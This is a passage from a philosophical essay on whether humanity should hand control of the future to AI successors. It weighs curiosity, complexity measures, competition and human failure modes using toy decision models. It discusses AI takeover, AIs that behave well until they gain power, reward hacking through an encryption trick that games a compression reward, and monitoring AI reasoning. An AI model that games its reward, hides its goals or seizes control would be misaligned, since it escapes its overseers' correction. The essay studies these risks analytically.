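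They also suggest that an AI that started out curious might replace its curiosity with a more efficient calculation. But if discovery is among its final goals, it would object to this as much as the cube maker would object to giving up cubes. It would replace its curiosity only if it saw it as an inefficient means to other goals. So whether or not an agent values discovery, it should tend to stay that way. In that case, a successor's curiosity depends mostly on how people trained it, and high intelligence alone won't make it curious.

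### The cheesecake eater

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an agent doesn't need a human sense of curiosity or boredom to avoid getting stuck in a rut. Their example is a superintelligence that wants to eat as many cheesecakes as possible, weighted by how tasty they are. It can't calculate the best recipe in advance, so it has to try some. Given a billion galaxies, it might spend a million years using up one of them on every plausible kind of cheesecake, never eating the same kind twice. Once further improvements became negligible, it would turn all the other galaxies into the best kind and eat that until the end of time, knowing but not caring that humans find this boring.

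A simple model shows why it would explore so little. Suppose the eater will have N cheesecakes in all, each new recipe is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 1, and the best recipe so far scores 1 − ε. Trying another recipe costs about half a point, because the average recipe scores 0.5 and the eater could have had one that scores nearly 1. The chance that the new recipe is better is ε, and when it is, it improves on the old one by ε/2 on average. The expected improvement is therefore ε²/2, which the eater can enjoy in nearly all of its N cheesecakes. It keeps exploring only while

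N · ε²/2 > 1/2, or ε > 1/√N.

If the eater will have N cheesecakes in total, finding a recipe within 1/√N of perfection takes √N attempts on average. When N is 10^18, it tries about a billion recipes, a billionth of its cheesecakes, and then repeats the best one. The share it spends exploring shrinks as N grows.

This affects v, the value of a future with worthless goals. The exploring phase might contain a lot of chemistry, engineering and invention. Even if this made the galaxy where it happened as good as one run by a successor with worthwhile goals, v would rise only from 0 to 0.0000001, assuming value is proportional to resources. So a future in which knowledge is only a means to cheesecake is worth almost nothing, unless small amounts of knowledge are very valuable.

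### Agents with limited computing power

Applying the formula for the value of information takes far more computation than any real agent has, because the agent must imagine every possible result, work out the best response to each and compare them. Schmidhuber accepts that ideal learners with unlimited computing power would discover for themselves whatever curiosity is useful. But a real agent may be able to perform only, say, 10 trillion operations a second, and its environment may seldom reward it. A robot rewarded only for finding the exit of an enormous maze has nothing to learn from until it stumbles on the exit. If it is also rewarded for learning how the maze works, it can start improving at once. Schmidhuber therefore recommends building curiosity in, and cites experiments in which it helped agents collect ordinary rewards faster. He assumes that a better explanation of the past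 always helps, and sets aside the possibility that curiosity might do harm.

This is a good reason for engineers to make AIs curious, particularly at the start of training, when an AI knows too little to judge what is worth finding out. It is weaker support for the claim that every intelligent agent ends up curious. A successor able to run a civilisation would know from long experience which kinds of research tend to be useful, and it could use rules of thumb where exact calculation took too much computing power. Chess programs similarly play well without a separate goal of keeping their pawns.

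Schmidhuber's design also puts external reward before curiosity, so the agent pursues discovery only when there is no external reward or it knows of no way to get more. A paperclip maker built like this would do research for its own sake only once it could find no way to make more paperclips, and by then it might have used its laboratories as raw material. If the designers added the two rewards together instead, the share of the future devoted to research would depend on the weights they chose.

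Yudkowsky and Soares concede that language models may end up with some useful strategies mixed into their final goals, as humans did. An AI rewarded for exploring early in training might go on liking to explore. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests, and it collected more keys than it could use, which shows how something useful in training can become a goal. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's version of curiosity to differ from ours, but such an AI could still want to discover things. So there is a fair chance that some successors will be curious. Excluding a bleak prior on this ground takes much more than a fair chance, because the prior can give a high probability to a successor that isn't curious.

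### What a curious successor might do

An AI that was curious about people wouldn't necessarily want them to be happy. Musk's comparison with Mars suggests only that it would rather study people than rocks. Alexander observes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies rarely fare well. A successor that found humans fascinating might want to see them suffer as well as flourish, perhaps keeping half of them miserable as a control group.

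Curiosity about any one subject also runs out. Researchers have occasionally built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, then returned to experiments that were less pleasant for the rats. A superintelligence that had studied human happiness for a thousand years might start to wonder about intelligent lizards. It also might not need a living society to study humans. Alexander predicts that it would scan everyone, vaporise the originals and run crude simulations to learn the general principles of intelligent life.

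These objections are mainly about what would happen to us. W concerns whether the future would have any value, and it could have some even if humanity were gone. For a hedonist, that would depend on whether the successor enjoyed its discoveries or its reward was just a number that a program tried to increase. Someone who counts knowledge as one of several goods would see some value in a galaxy of laboratories, but perhaps not much, since it could also contain no friendship and many unhappy research subjects. If the parts of value multiply, as in Moorhouse and MacAskill's model, a perfect score for knowledge can't make up for scores near zero elsewhere.

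The third objection is that an AI might be curious in a way nobody intended. Alexander imagines an AI whose trainers reward it for anything that looks curious, such as uncovering Mayan cities in Guatemala or sending probes to Neptune's moons. It might really want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, and could do that best by emptying the solar system, which would leave no positions to get wrong. It might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because they would complicate matters. Or it might seek out complexity by a formal measure that ranks random noise above human beings, and replace us with noise. All three goals could lead to the same behaviour in training, as "get the coin" and "go right" did in CoinRun.

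### Noise and secret codes

Rewarding compression progress avoids the problem with noise. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, describes an agent among red and blue boxes. Each red box contains a new, easily learned geometric pattern, and each blue box contains a generator of white noise. An agent that sought unpredictable data would open the blue boxes. Schmidhuber's agent learns to open the red ones, because a million bits of noise still take a million bits to store however long the agent studies them. It also finds a permanently dark room boring, because it can soon predict everything it will see there.

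The other two objections still apply. The reward depends only on the bits saved, so an experiment that hurts someone is rewarded as much as a harmless one that teaches the same lesson. The agent would also get bored with humans, because the reward is defined so that it fades as the agent learns to compress what they do. Its interest in the world as a whole might last much longer. Schmidhuber notes that no general method can find the shortest program that produces a given set of data, so the agent could seldom be sure that it had found every regularity. The cheesecake eater, by contrast, stops exploring when exploration no longer improves the cheesecake.

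Science may not be the easiest way to earn the reward. When Schmidhuber presented the idea in a 2009 talk, Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI could build a device that encrypts a long run of 1s with a secret key and later reveals the key. While the key is hidden, a million encrypted 1s look like a million random bits. Once the AI has the key, which might be 256 bits long, it can store the whole stream as the key and a short instruction. This saves almost a million bits, more than the robot earned for discovering gravity, and the AI can repeat the trick forever with new keys. A successor that wanted only compression progress might fill the universe with these devices.

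Schmidhuber could answer that an agent learns nothing new from the trick after the first time, and he could try to define progress so that the trick doesn't count. That might work, but some other trick might then earn more reward than science does. Humans don't face this problem in the same way, because we also care what we are learning about. Most people find a quarrel between two friends more interesting than the electrons in carbon, regardless of which would do more to improve their powers of compression. Making an AI curious about what we would want it to study could be nearly as hard as giving it our values.

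### Humans as a source of data

*Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* argues that almost any superintelligence would keep humanity alive as something to learn from, even if discovery were not its final goal. On this account, an agent becomes more intelligent by finding patterns in complex data, and human civilisation is the richest known source of complexity. Simulations would be no substitute because they only unfold what the agent already knows, and most of the universe is gas and empty space. A paperclip maximiser that might one day meet a screwdriver maximiser would want every advantage it could get, so once it was safe from us, it would spread through space and leave Earth intact to study. Humans sterilise Mars probes and protect the isolated people of the Nicobar Islands, which the essay cites as signs of the same tendency.

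If this worked, it would matter a great deal to people who care mostly about what happens near home. An earlier example valued letting humans keep the solar system at 38, compared with 40 for full human control. With v at 38, the break-even point is about 0.97, and on a prior of 0.9 handing over is worth about 44. But if value is proportional to resources, one inhabited planet adds almost nothing to v.

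It might not work. A commenter on the essay asks how likely it is that free and happy humans are the best source of surprises, when the superintelligence could force us to be creative, breed more compliant organisms or design a chaotic machine. The essay's author replies that interference would contaminate the data, much as a language model learns less from text that other language models wrote. That gives the superintelligence some reason to leave one population alone, but not to do so forever. The claim about simulations is also too strong, since chess and Go programs can learn by playing against themselves, even though every game follows from rules they already have. A limited agent can learn a lot by working out the consequences of what it knows, so humans may be less necessary than the essay suggests.

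### Is complexity valuable in itself?

Someone might care more about whether the future is complex than about who is curious. They could find a universe of paperclips worthless because it is monotonous, and expect any advanced civilisation to be complex enough to have value whatever its goals.

Much depends on what "complex" means. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov gave the best-known formal definition, in which the complexity K(x) of a string of bits x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A string of a million 1s has very low complexity, because a short program can print them. A string recording a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because with no pattern to exploit, the program has to contain the whole string.

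Nearly all strings, like the coin tosses, can barely be compressed. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n − 10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, and each program outputs at most one string. So fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than 10 bits. Kolmogorov complexity is therefore highest for noise. English has many regularities, so a novel has a lower complexity than random letters of the same length, and an AI that maximised K would prefer the random letters.

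In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure that avoids this result. The logical depth of a string is roughly how long a computer needs to produce it from one of its shortest descriptions:

depth(x) = min { running time of p : p outputs x and is at most b bits longer than K(x) },

where b is a small allowance. A million 1s are shallow because the short program finishes quickly. Noise is shallow too, since its shortest program just copies out the string. A deep object has a short description that takes a great deal of work to unfold, as a living thing might, given how long evolution took to arrive at it. Bennett also showed that a fast process is very unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one, so depth is a sign of a long history.

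Depth is closer to what people admire in a civilisation, but something can be deep and pointless. An example is a table of the best move in every position of a board game far larger than chess. A short program can produce the table by following the rules and searching every line of play. If there is no shortcut, the search takes an enormous time, so the table is very deep. A successor that filled the galaxies with such tables would be doing something about as pointless as counting grains of sand.

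| What fills a galaxy | Kolmogorov complexity | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|
| Identical paperclips, ignoring their atoms | Very low | Low |
| Random noise | Highest | Low |
| Solved board games | Low | Very high |
| A flourishing civilisation | High | High |

Complicated goals don't guarantee a worthwhile future either. Yudkowsky and Soares use simple goals such as cheesecake as illustrations, but expect the preferences of real AIs to be "wildly complex". They describe an AI that wants 200 unrelated things, including some inhuman kind of symmetry and code that uses memory elegantly. Its universe would be more varied than one full of paperclips, but whether it would be better depends on what the variety consists of, which neither measure takes into account.

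Many people who care about variety and discovery would accept the more modest view that complexity is necessary for value but not sufficient. This view doesn't help exclude W, because it adds a way for a future to be worthless without guaranteeing that any complex future has value.

### Competition among successors

Even if a paperclip maximiser is possible, it might not last among rivals. An agent that keeps growing in power has to redesign itself and create successors, and it can seldom be sure that they will share its goals. If it insists on an exact match, it must check every new design and may reject powerful ones it doesn't understand. Agents that accept almost any capable descendant can take more risks and make copies more freely, so over many generations they should come to control more resources. Agents with a single fixed goal would die out, leaving a changing population that might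 resemble an alien ecosystem more than a paperclip factory. If such a future were worth a tenth as much as human control, v would be 4 and the break-even point 0.625.

The obvious reply is that a paperclip maker can compete as fiercely as anyone else while there is something to compete for, and make its paperclips afterwards. The instruction to do so would take up very little of a space probe's memory. If carrying it slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, a journey of 10 billion light years at close to the speed of light would take less than four days longer. The expansion of the universe puts everything beyond a few billion light years or so out of reach, so rivals couldn't exploit this tiny advantage indefinitely. Digital minds can also keep redundant copies of their goals and correct errors in them, which living things do much less reliably.

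This reply applies equally to agents with worthwhile goals and agents with worthless ones, since happy civilisations could also expand first and devote their resources to good lives later. If patience works, selection has little effect on final goals, and the probability of W stays roughly where it was. If it fails because no agent can preserve its goals through so many redesigns, kindness and the love of beauty are as much at risk as the goal of making paperclips. Selection would then favour whatever helps agents spread, and spreading is itself a very simple goal. Heylighen made an exception to his own optimism for AI agents of this sort.

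Bostrom described where this might lead in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), which uses uploaded human minds as its main example. In one scenario, minds find it cheaper to hire standard modules for arithmetic, language and other tasks than to do the work themselves, and they outsource more and more until no unified mind is left, and perhaps nothing conscious. In another, consciousness survives, but play, humour, love and art disappear because they no longer help anyone compete, leaving only work. Either civilisation could be immensely productive and, by most measures, very complex.

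Bostrom thought that preventing this would require a "singleton", a single authority powerful enough to control how the whole population evolves. This is a problem for anyone who relies on competition to eliminate worthless goals, because a singleton with such goals would have no rivals, and without a singleton, competition may eliminate what we value. Parts of a singleton might still compete with each other, but competition strong enough to change its goals could produce the same bad results.

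### How far the arguments could lower u

Let c be the probability that a successor wants discovery enough to shape the future around it, k the probability that such a future is worth having, and q the probability of W if the successor isn't curious in this way. Then

P(W) = c(1 − k) + (1 − c)q.

With a future under W worth 0, the rule favours handing over when the highest P(W) in the credal set is below 0.6. The table sets q at 0.9:

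| Successor is curious (c) | Curious future is worth having (k) | P(W) | Verdict if this is the bleakest prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.84 | keep control |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.72 | keep control |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.66 | keep control |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | break even |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.18 | hand over |

Neither premise is enough alone. Even if curious futures were certain to be worthwhile, c would have to exceed a third. If every successor were curious, P(W) would equal 1 − k, so k would have to exceed 0.4. To bring P(W) down to 0.05, k would have to be at least 0.95 under every prior in the set.

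The second premise is harder to secure. People might bring c close to 1 by following Musk's plan if they learned how to give an AI the goal they intended, and they could test their methods on smaller systems first. But no engineering can make knowledge valuable, on a hedonist's view, when nobody enjoys having it. Engineers could instead build an AI that is curious about the right things and kind to what it studies, but then much of the outcome's worth would depend on the AI's other values rather than its curiosity.

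The same formula applies to competition if c is the probability that competition keeps shaping successors' goals and k is the probability that the winners create something worthwhile. If c is 0.5 and q is 0.9, k would have to exceed 0.7. Bostrom's two scenarios make that easy to doubt, as does any prior on which the successor is a single agent with no rivals.

Only one of the arguments from curiosity, complexity and competition has to succeed, but their chances of success aren't independent, because all three depend on finding value in an activity such as research, elaboration or growth whether or not anyone benefits from it. Suppose each has a 0.3 chance of guaranteeing a worthwhile future, and the probability of W is 0.9 if all three fail. If the chances were independent, P(W) would be 0.9 × 0.7³, or about 0.31, and even this prior would favour handing over. On a prior where the arguments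 succeed or fail together, P(W) is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and the maxmin rule keeps human control.

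## Must the same doubt extend to humanity's own future?

So far we have assumed that keeping human control is worth 40 for certain, so bleak priors could count against handing over control but not against keeping it. Yet humans could also produce a worthless future. Their values might drift until they cared about nothing worth having, they might run huge numbers of digital minds without caring whether those minds suffer, or a few people might seize control and keep everything for themselves. Anyone whose standard admits a prior on which a successor's goals are probably worthless needs a reason to exclude one that is equally pessimistic about humans.

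### The example without a sure thing

Suppose human control is worth 80 if human values stay worthwhile and 0 if they don't, while handing over is still worth 100 or 0. Let h be the highest probability that any admitted prior assigns to human values failing. The lowest expected value of human control is then 80(1 − h), and the lowest expected value of handing over is 100(1 − u).

| h (human values fail) | u (successor's goals are worthless) | Human control | Handing over | Verdict |
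|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 40 | 10 | keep control |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 8 | 10 | hand over |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 76 | 95 | hand over |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | tie |

The rule favours human control only when u is greater than 0.2 + 0.8h. That never happens if u and h are equal, because the doubts cancel out and the verdict depends on the assumption that a successful handover (100) is better than successful human control (80). If we swapped those two figures, the rule would favour human control when the doubts were equal. The 10 to 8 result is therefore a poor reason to hand over, though it does show that caution alone doesn't justify keeping control.

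The same thing happens with a contamination set and its stray share ε. If the best guess is a 0.05 probability that successors' goals are worthless and a 0.2 probability that humans fail, the worst cases are 95(1 − ε) for AIs and 64(1 − ε) for humans. Handing over has the better worst case at every ε below 1. For caution to favour humans, people would have to distrust their guess about AIs more than their guess about themselves. If ε were 0.1 for humans, it would have to be above about 0.39 for AIs.

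Doubt about both futures can also make a split attractive, whereas a proportional split was never attractive when humanity's future was worth a sure 40. Suppose one prior puts the probability of failure at 0.9 for the AI and 0.1 for humanity, and another reverses these. Handing over half is worth 41 on the first prior and 49 on the second, far better than the worst case of handing over everything or nothing. But this requires a successor that respects the split, and it stops working if the set includes a prior of 0.9 for both, on which handing over half is worth 9.

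### Arguments that condemn any descendants

In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2025) objects that the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book would also have us condemn our great-grandchildren. If training leaves an AI's later goals unpredictable, culture and natural selection do the same to the goals of any descendants. Some people answer that AIs will change faster, or that human desires are less pliable. Hanson expects human culture to change quickly too, doubts that speed in clock time matters, and thinks culture makes us quite pliable.

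He doesn't conclude that we should fear our great-grandchildren. He thinks joy is probably common among minds, that past training predicts something about later behaviour, and that people may have a long time to react to what AIs do. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he calls AIs our descendants because we are giving them tendencies, such as laughter, love and inquiry, that they will pass on to the AIs they build. He adds that natural selection favours instincts for supporting one's descendants, even very different ones. This point about selection has little to do with W, since a lineage can spread without creating anything of value.

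Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* also extends the doubt about AIs to humans, arguing from the fragility of value. Two people's values may agree about familiar options because they formed around the same cases. A very powerful agent searches a much larger range of options, where those values may disagree. The best option according to slightly wrong values might then be no better, according to the right ones, than an option picked at random. This argument isn't limited to AIs. Classical utilitarians and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, have much in common today, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarians would aim for a universe of bliss and the negative utilitarians for an empty one.

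Taken to its extreme, the argument implies that you can't trust yourself after reading a book that slightly changed your values. Carlsmith rejects this and thinks a great many humans would create a future far better than one full of paperclips. He suggests that much of the danger in these scenarios comes from imagining any agent as dictator of the universe. People with different values live together now partly because they can check each other's power. Human control therefore has an advantage if it keeps power divided and a handover to AIs would concentrate it. But people could divide power among many AIs, and humans could also let one person take over.

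### Three ways for humans to fail

Hanson worries that little now keeps human culture and its values on course. According to his *Our Big Oops*, the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures three centuries ago, and war, famine and disease soon replaced any that adopted harmful norms. Now the world economy doubles in under twenty years, elites everywhere share one culture, and cultures rarely die, so norms can drift a long way. He predicts that population will fall and innovation will stall, after which small religious groups such as the Amish, who double every twenty years, could dominate the world in a few centuries.

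This is an argument that human norms will become maladaptive, which is different from becoming worthless. A world of Amish farmers would still have families, friendship and music. The argument is evidence that our descendants will disagree with us, but only weak evidence for a high h.

Competition might do more damage. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes "evolutionary" futures, in which competition produces a world almost nobody would have chosen. The rise of agriculture may be an example. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but farmers could feed more people per acre, so they tended to win fights over land. Digital minds could evolve much faster, because people could copy and modify them easily. Employers might favour minds that enjoy their work, or minds that are terrified of doing it badly.

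Assadi thinks a world government, strong coordination between states or a strong advantage for defenders could each prevent competition from producing a future nobody chose. If competition wins whenever all three are missing, the chance of such a future is at least the chance that all three are missing. That is 0.125 if each has a 0.5 chance of being missing given that the ones before it are, and 0.73 if each has a 0.9 chance. But Assadi leaves open how bad an unchosen future would be, and agriculture didn't make human life worthless. If the safeguards always worked when present, and every unchosen future were worthless, each of those chances would have to be about 0.97 for this route alone to bring h to 0.9.

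Indifference to digital minds could make humanity's future worse even if our values don't change. Barnett's point that few people want to fill the universe with happy minds is relevant here, and so is factory farming. A human civilisation might be pleasant for its citizens and terrible for the far more numerous minds that work for them. A value of 0 for human failure would then be too high. If the value is −20, the worst case with h at 0.5 falls from 40 to 30.

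The third danger is rule by a tiny group that seizes power with the help of AI, a possibility Tom Davidson of Forethought discusses in an interview with 80,000 Hours. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) tentatively leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, while developers try to reward AIs only for good behaviour and can monitor them more closely than anyone can monitor a person.

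He then takes into account that only some humans and some AIs would seize power. If an AI did so, part of its training would have failed, but perhaps the training failed to make it accept control and still gave it good values. Humans who did so would probably be unusually narcissistic or ruthless, and more likely than AIs to be sadistic or vengeful. In humans' favor, we know roughly what they want, while future AIs may spend most of their training on automated tasks. Davidson worries that this could give AIs drives such as finishing on schedule, which might waste much of the future.

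He compares takeovers, whereas W concerns AIs to which people hand over power voluntarily, and these needn't be the kind that would seize it. Most of his case against humans also applies only to futures in which a small group takes over. Suppose the probability of such a takeover is 0.3 under some prior, with an 80% chance that the result is worthless, and that human values have a 20% chance of failing otherwise. The probability of human failure is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. For it to reach 0.9 with the same 20%, the probability of a takeover would have to be 0.875, even if every such takeover had a worthless result.

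### What human history can exclude

The most natural reply is that we know much more about humans than about AI successors. The norms people argue about have certainly changed, but the things they enjoy seem to change less. Reducing Suffering's *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* suggests that medieval peasants might be horrified by modern attitudes to sex, religion and equality. But they would recognise a good deal of what we enjoy. Davidson observes that people a thousand years ago might have said that only God was good, though they also loved friendships, stories, games and food.

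If human values never became worthless in the last 100 centuries, that record can exclude some priors about humans. The record has a probability of about 0.006 under a prior with a 5% chance of failure in each century, and a probability of 1 under a prior on which human values never fail. A rejection threshold of 1/100 would exclude the first prior, because the record is less than 1/100 as likely under it as under the second.

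However, human values might be safe only until technology removes the usual constraints, and then usually fail. A prior that assumes this also predicted those 100 centuries perfectly, so no threshold can exclude it. It is the human version of the AI that behaves well until it has power. Every society in the record consisted of people who aged, died and needed one another's help, but a ruler with advanced AI might escape all three limits.

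Commenters on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* disagree about how much this matters. One argues that past conquerors were sometimes kind because they needed allies, and that if Hitler had needed no one, he might have killed more than 95% of humanity and replaced them with AIs he liked better. Another replies that a tyrant would want people around, because most human desires beyond physical needs involve other people, even if the desire is to make everyone cower. The first commenter thinks AIs could satisfy those desires too. Even if the second is right, the survival of people kept alive to cower would be little evidence that the future was worthwhile.

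### Judging by human standards

Another reply, which doesn't depend on history, is that if our standards for judging the future come from human nature and upbringing, we should expect other humans to meet them more often than a mind with a different origin would. Other humans share the influences that shaped our tastes, whereas it would be a surprising coincidence if an alien's tastes matched ours.

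This is a good reason for a lower best guess about human failure. It doesn't put a firm limit on h, because, as Carlsmith points out, nobody has shown that human similarities are enough when a person has unlimited power. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, also doubt that human preferences are obviously the right target for AIs, since some humans are sociopaths and sadists. A moral realist could go further and say humans might share the same mistakes. And if AIs learn their values largely from human writing, some of the similarity among humans extends to them.

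### Handing over later

Human control might also be worth keeping because people could still hand it over to AI later, when they know more, while taking it back would be much harder. A commenter in the same discussion of Davidson's essay makes the related point that people living under a tyrant may eventually get a better world, whereas extinction rules that out.

To see how much this is worth, take a prior that gives 0.9 to both kinds of failure and treats them as independent. Handing over now is worth 10, and keeping control forever is worth 8. Now let people wait, test a successor and hand over if it passes. Let d be the probability that human values fail before they make this choice, and let s be the probability that a successor with worthless goals passes. A good successor always passes, and people whose values have failed get 0 because they choose successors to suit themselves. Waiting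 and relying on the test is worth

10(1 − d) + 7.2(1 − s).

The first term comes from good successors, and the second from rejecting bad ones and keeping control, assuming the same overall 0.1 chance that human values last. If the test is too unreliable to use, people can ignore it and get 8.

| Human values fail before the choice (d) | Bad successors never pass | Half pass | All pass |
|---|---|---|---|
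| 0.1 | 16.2 | 12.6 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 12.2 | 8.6 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 9.2 | 8 | 8 |

Waiting is worth more than the 10 for handing over now if the tests are good and human values hold up in the meantime. So even someone equally pessimistic about AIs and humanity's distant future can reasonably want to wait, if most of the human danger comes later. An advocate of handing over now has to argue that better tests are unlikely or that the people in charge will soon get worse.

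The second argument has some force. Assadi points out that competition may change what decision-makers value before they can stop it, so a later choice would already reflect the damage. A small group that took power might never allow the choice. Human control can become irreversible too, since Assadi describes technologies that might let leaders live indefinitely and let AI systems preserve a set of values without drift. These technologies would keep d low if decent people held them, but they would also let a tyrant keep power forever.

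### Evidence for treating humans and AIs differently

Defending the asymmetry requires showing that the evidence limits the probability of human failure more than it limits the probability of worthless successor goals. In the example, lowering h to 0.5 while u stays at 0.9 would be more than enough, because the break-even value of h at that u is 0.875. Showing that humans will probably be fine isn't enough, because an advocate of AI successors can say the same about the successors.

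Evidence about shared biology fits this requirement best. People in very different cultures want company, play and affection, which is stronger evidence about future humans than about AIs, whose designs can change much faster. Genetic engineering or uploading could make it weaker evidence about future humans. History can't rule out that advanced AI will let bad rulers stay in power. Evidence that courts and elections can still remove such rulers would address that danger, but it would be weak evidence about a successor's final goals.

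A defender could also argue that a handover adds a way to fail. Suppose AIs get their values from us and then face every danger that human values face. Under human control, the future goes well if those values survive, which has probability 1 − h on the bleakest prior. After a handover, the AIs must also have learned the values correctly, which has probability 1 − f. The comparison is then between 80(1 − h) for human control and 100(1 − h)(1 − f) for a handover. As long as h is below 1, the factor 1 − h cancels, and the rule favours human control whenever f is above 0.2. On these assumptions, the defender can concede that humanity may be untrustworthy and need only show that the set should include, along with the pessimism about humans, a prior on which AIs have more than a one in five chance of learning the wrong values.

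But AIs might not inherit all our dangers. Developers might train them without our cruelty, and they might preserve good values through changes that would corrupt human institutions. If monitoring an AI's reasoning became a reliable way to detect worthless goals, it could lower u much more than anything people can learn about a future ruler's mind would lower h. The evidence would then favour doubting humanity's future more than the AIs'.
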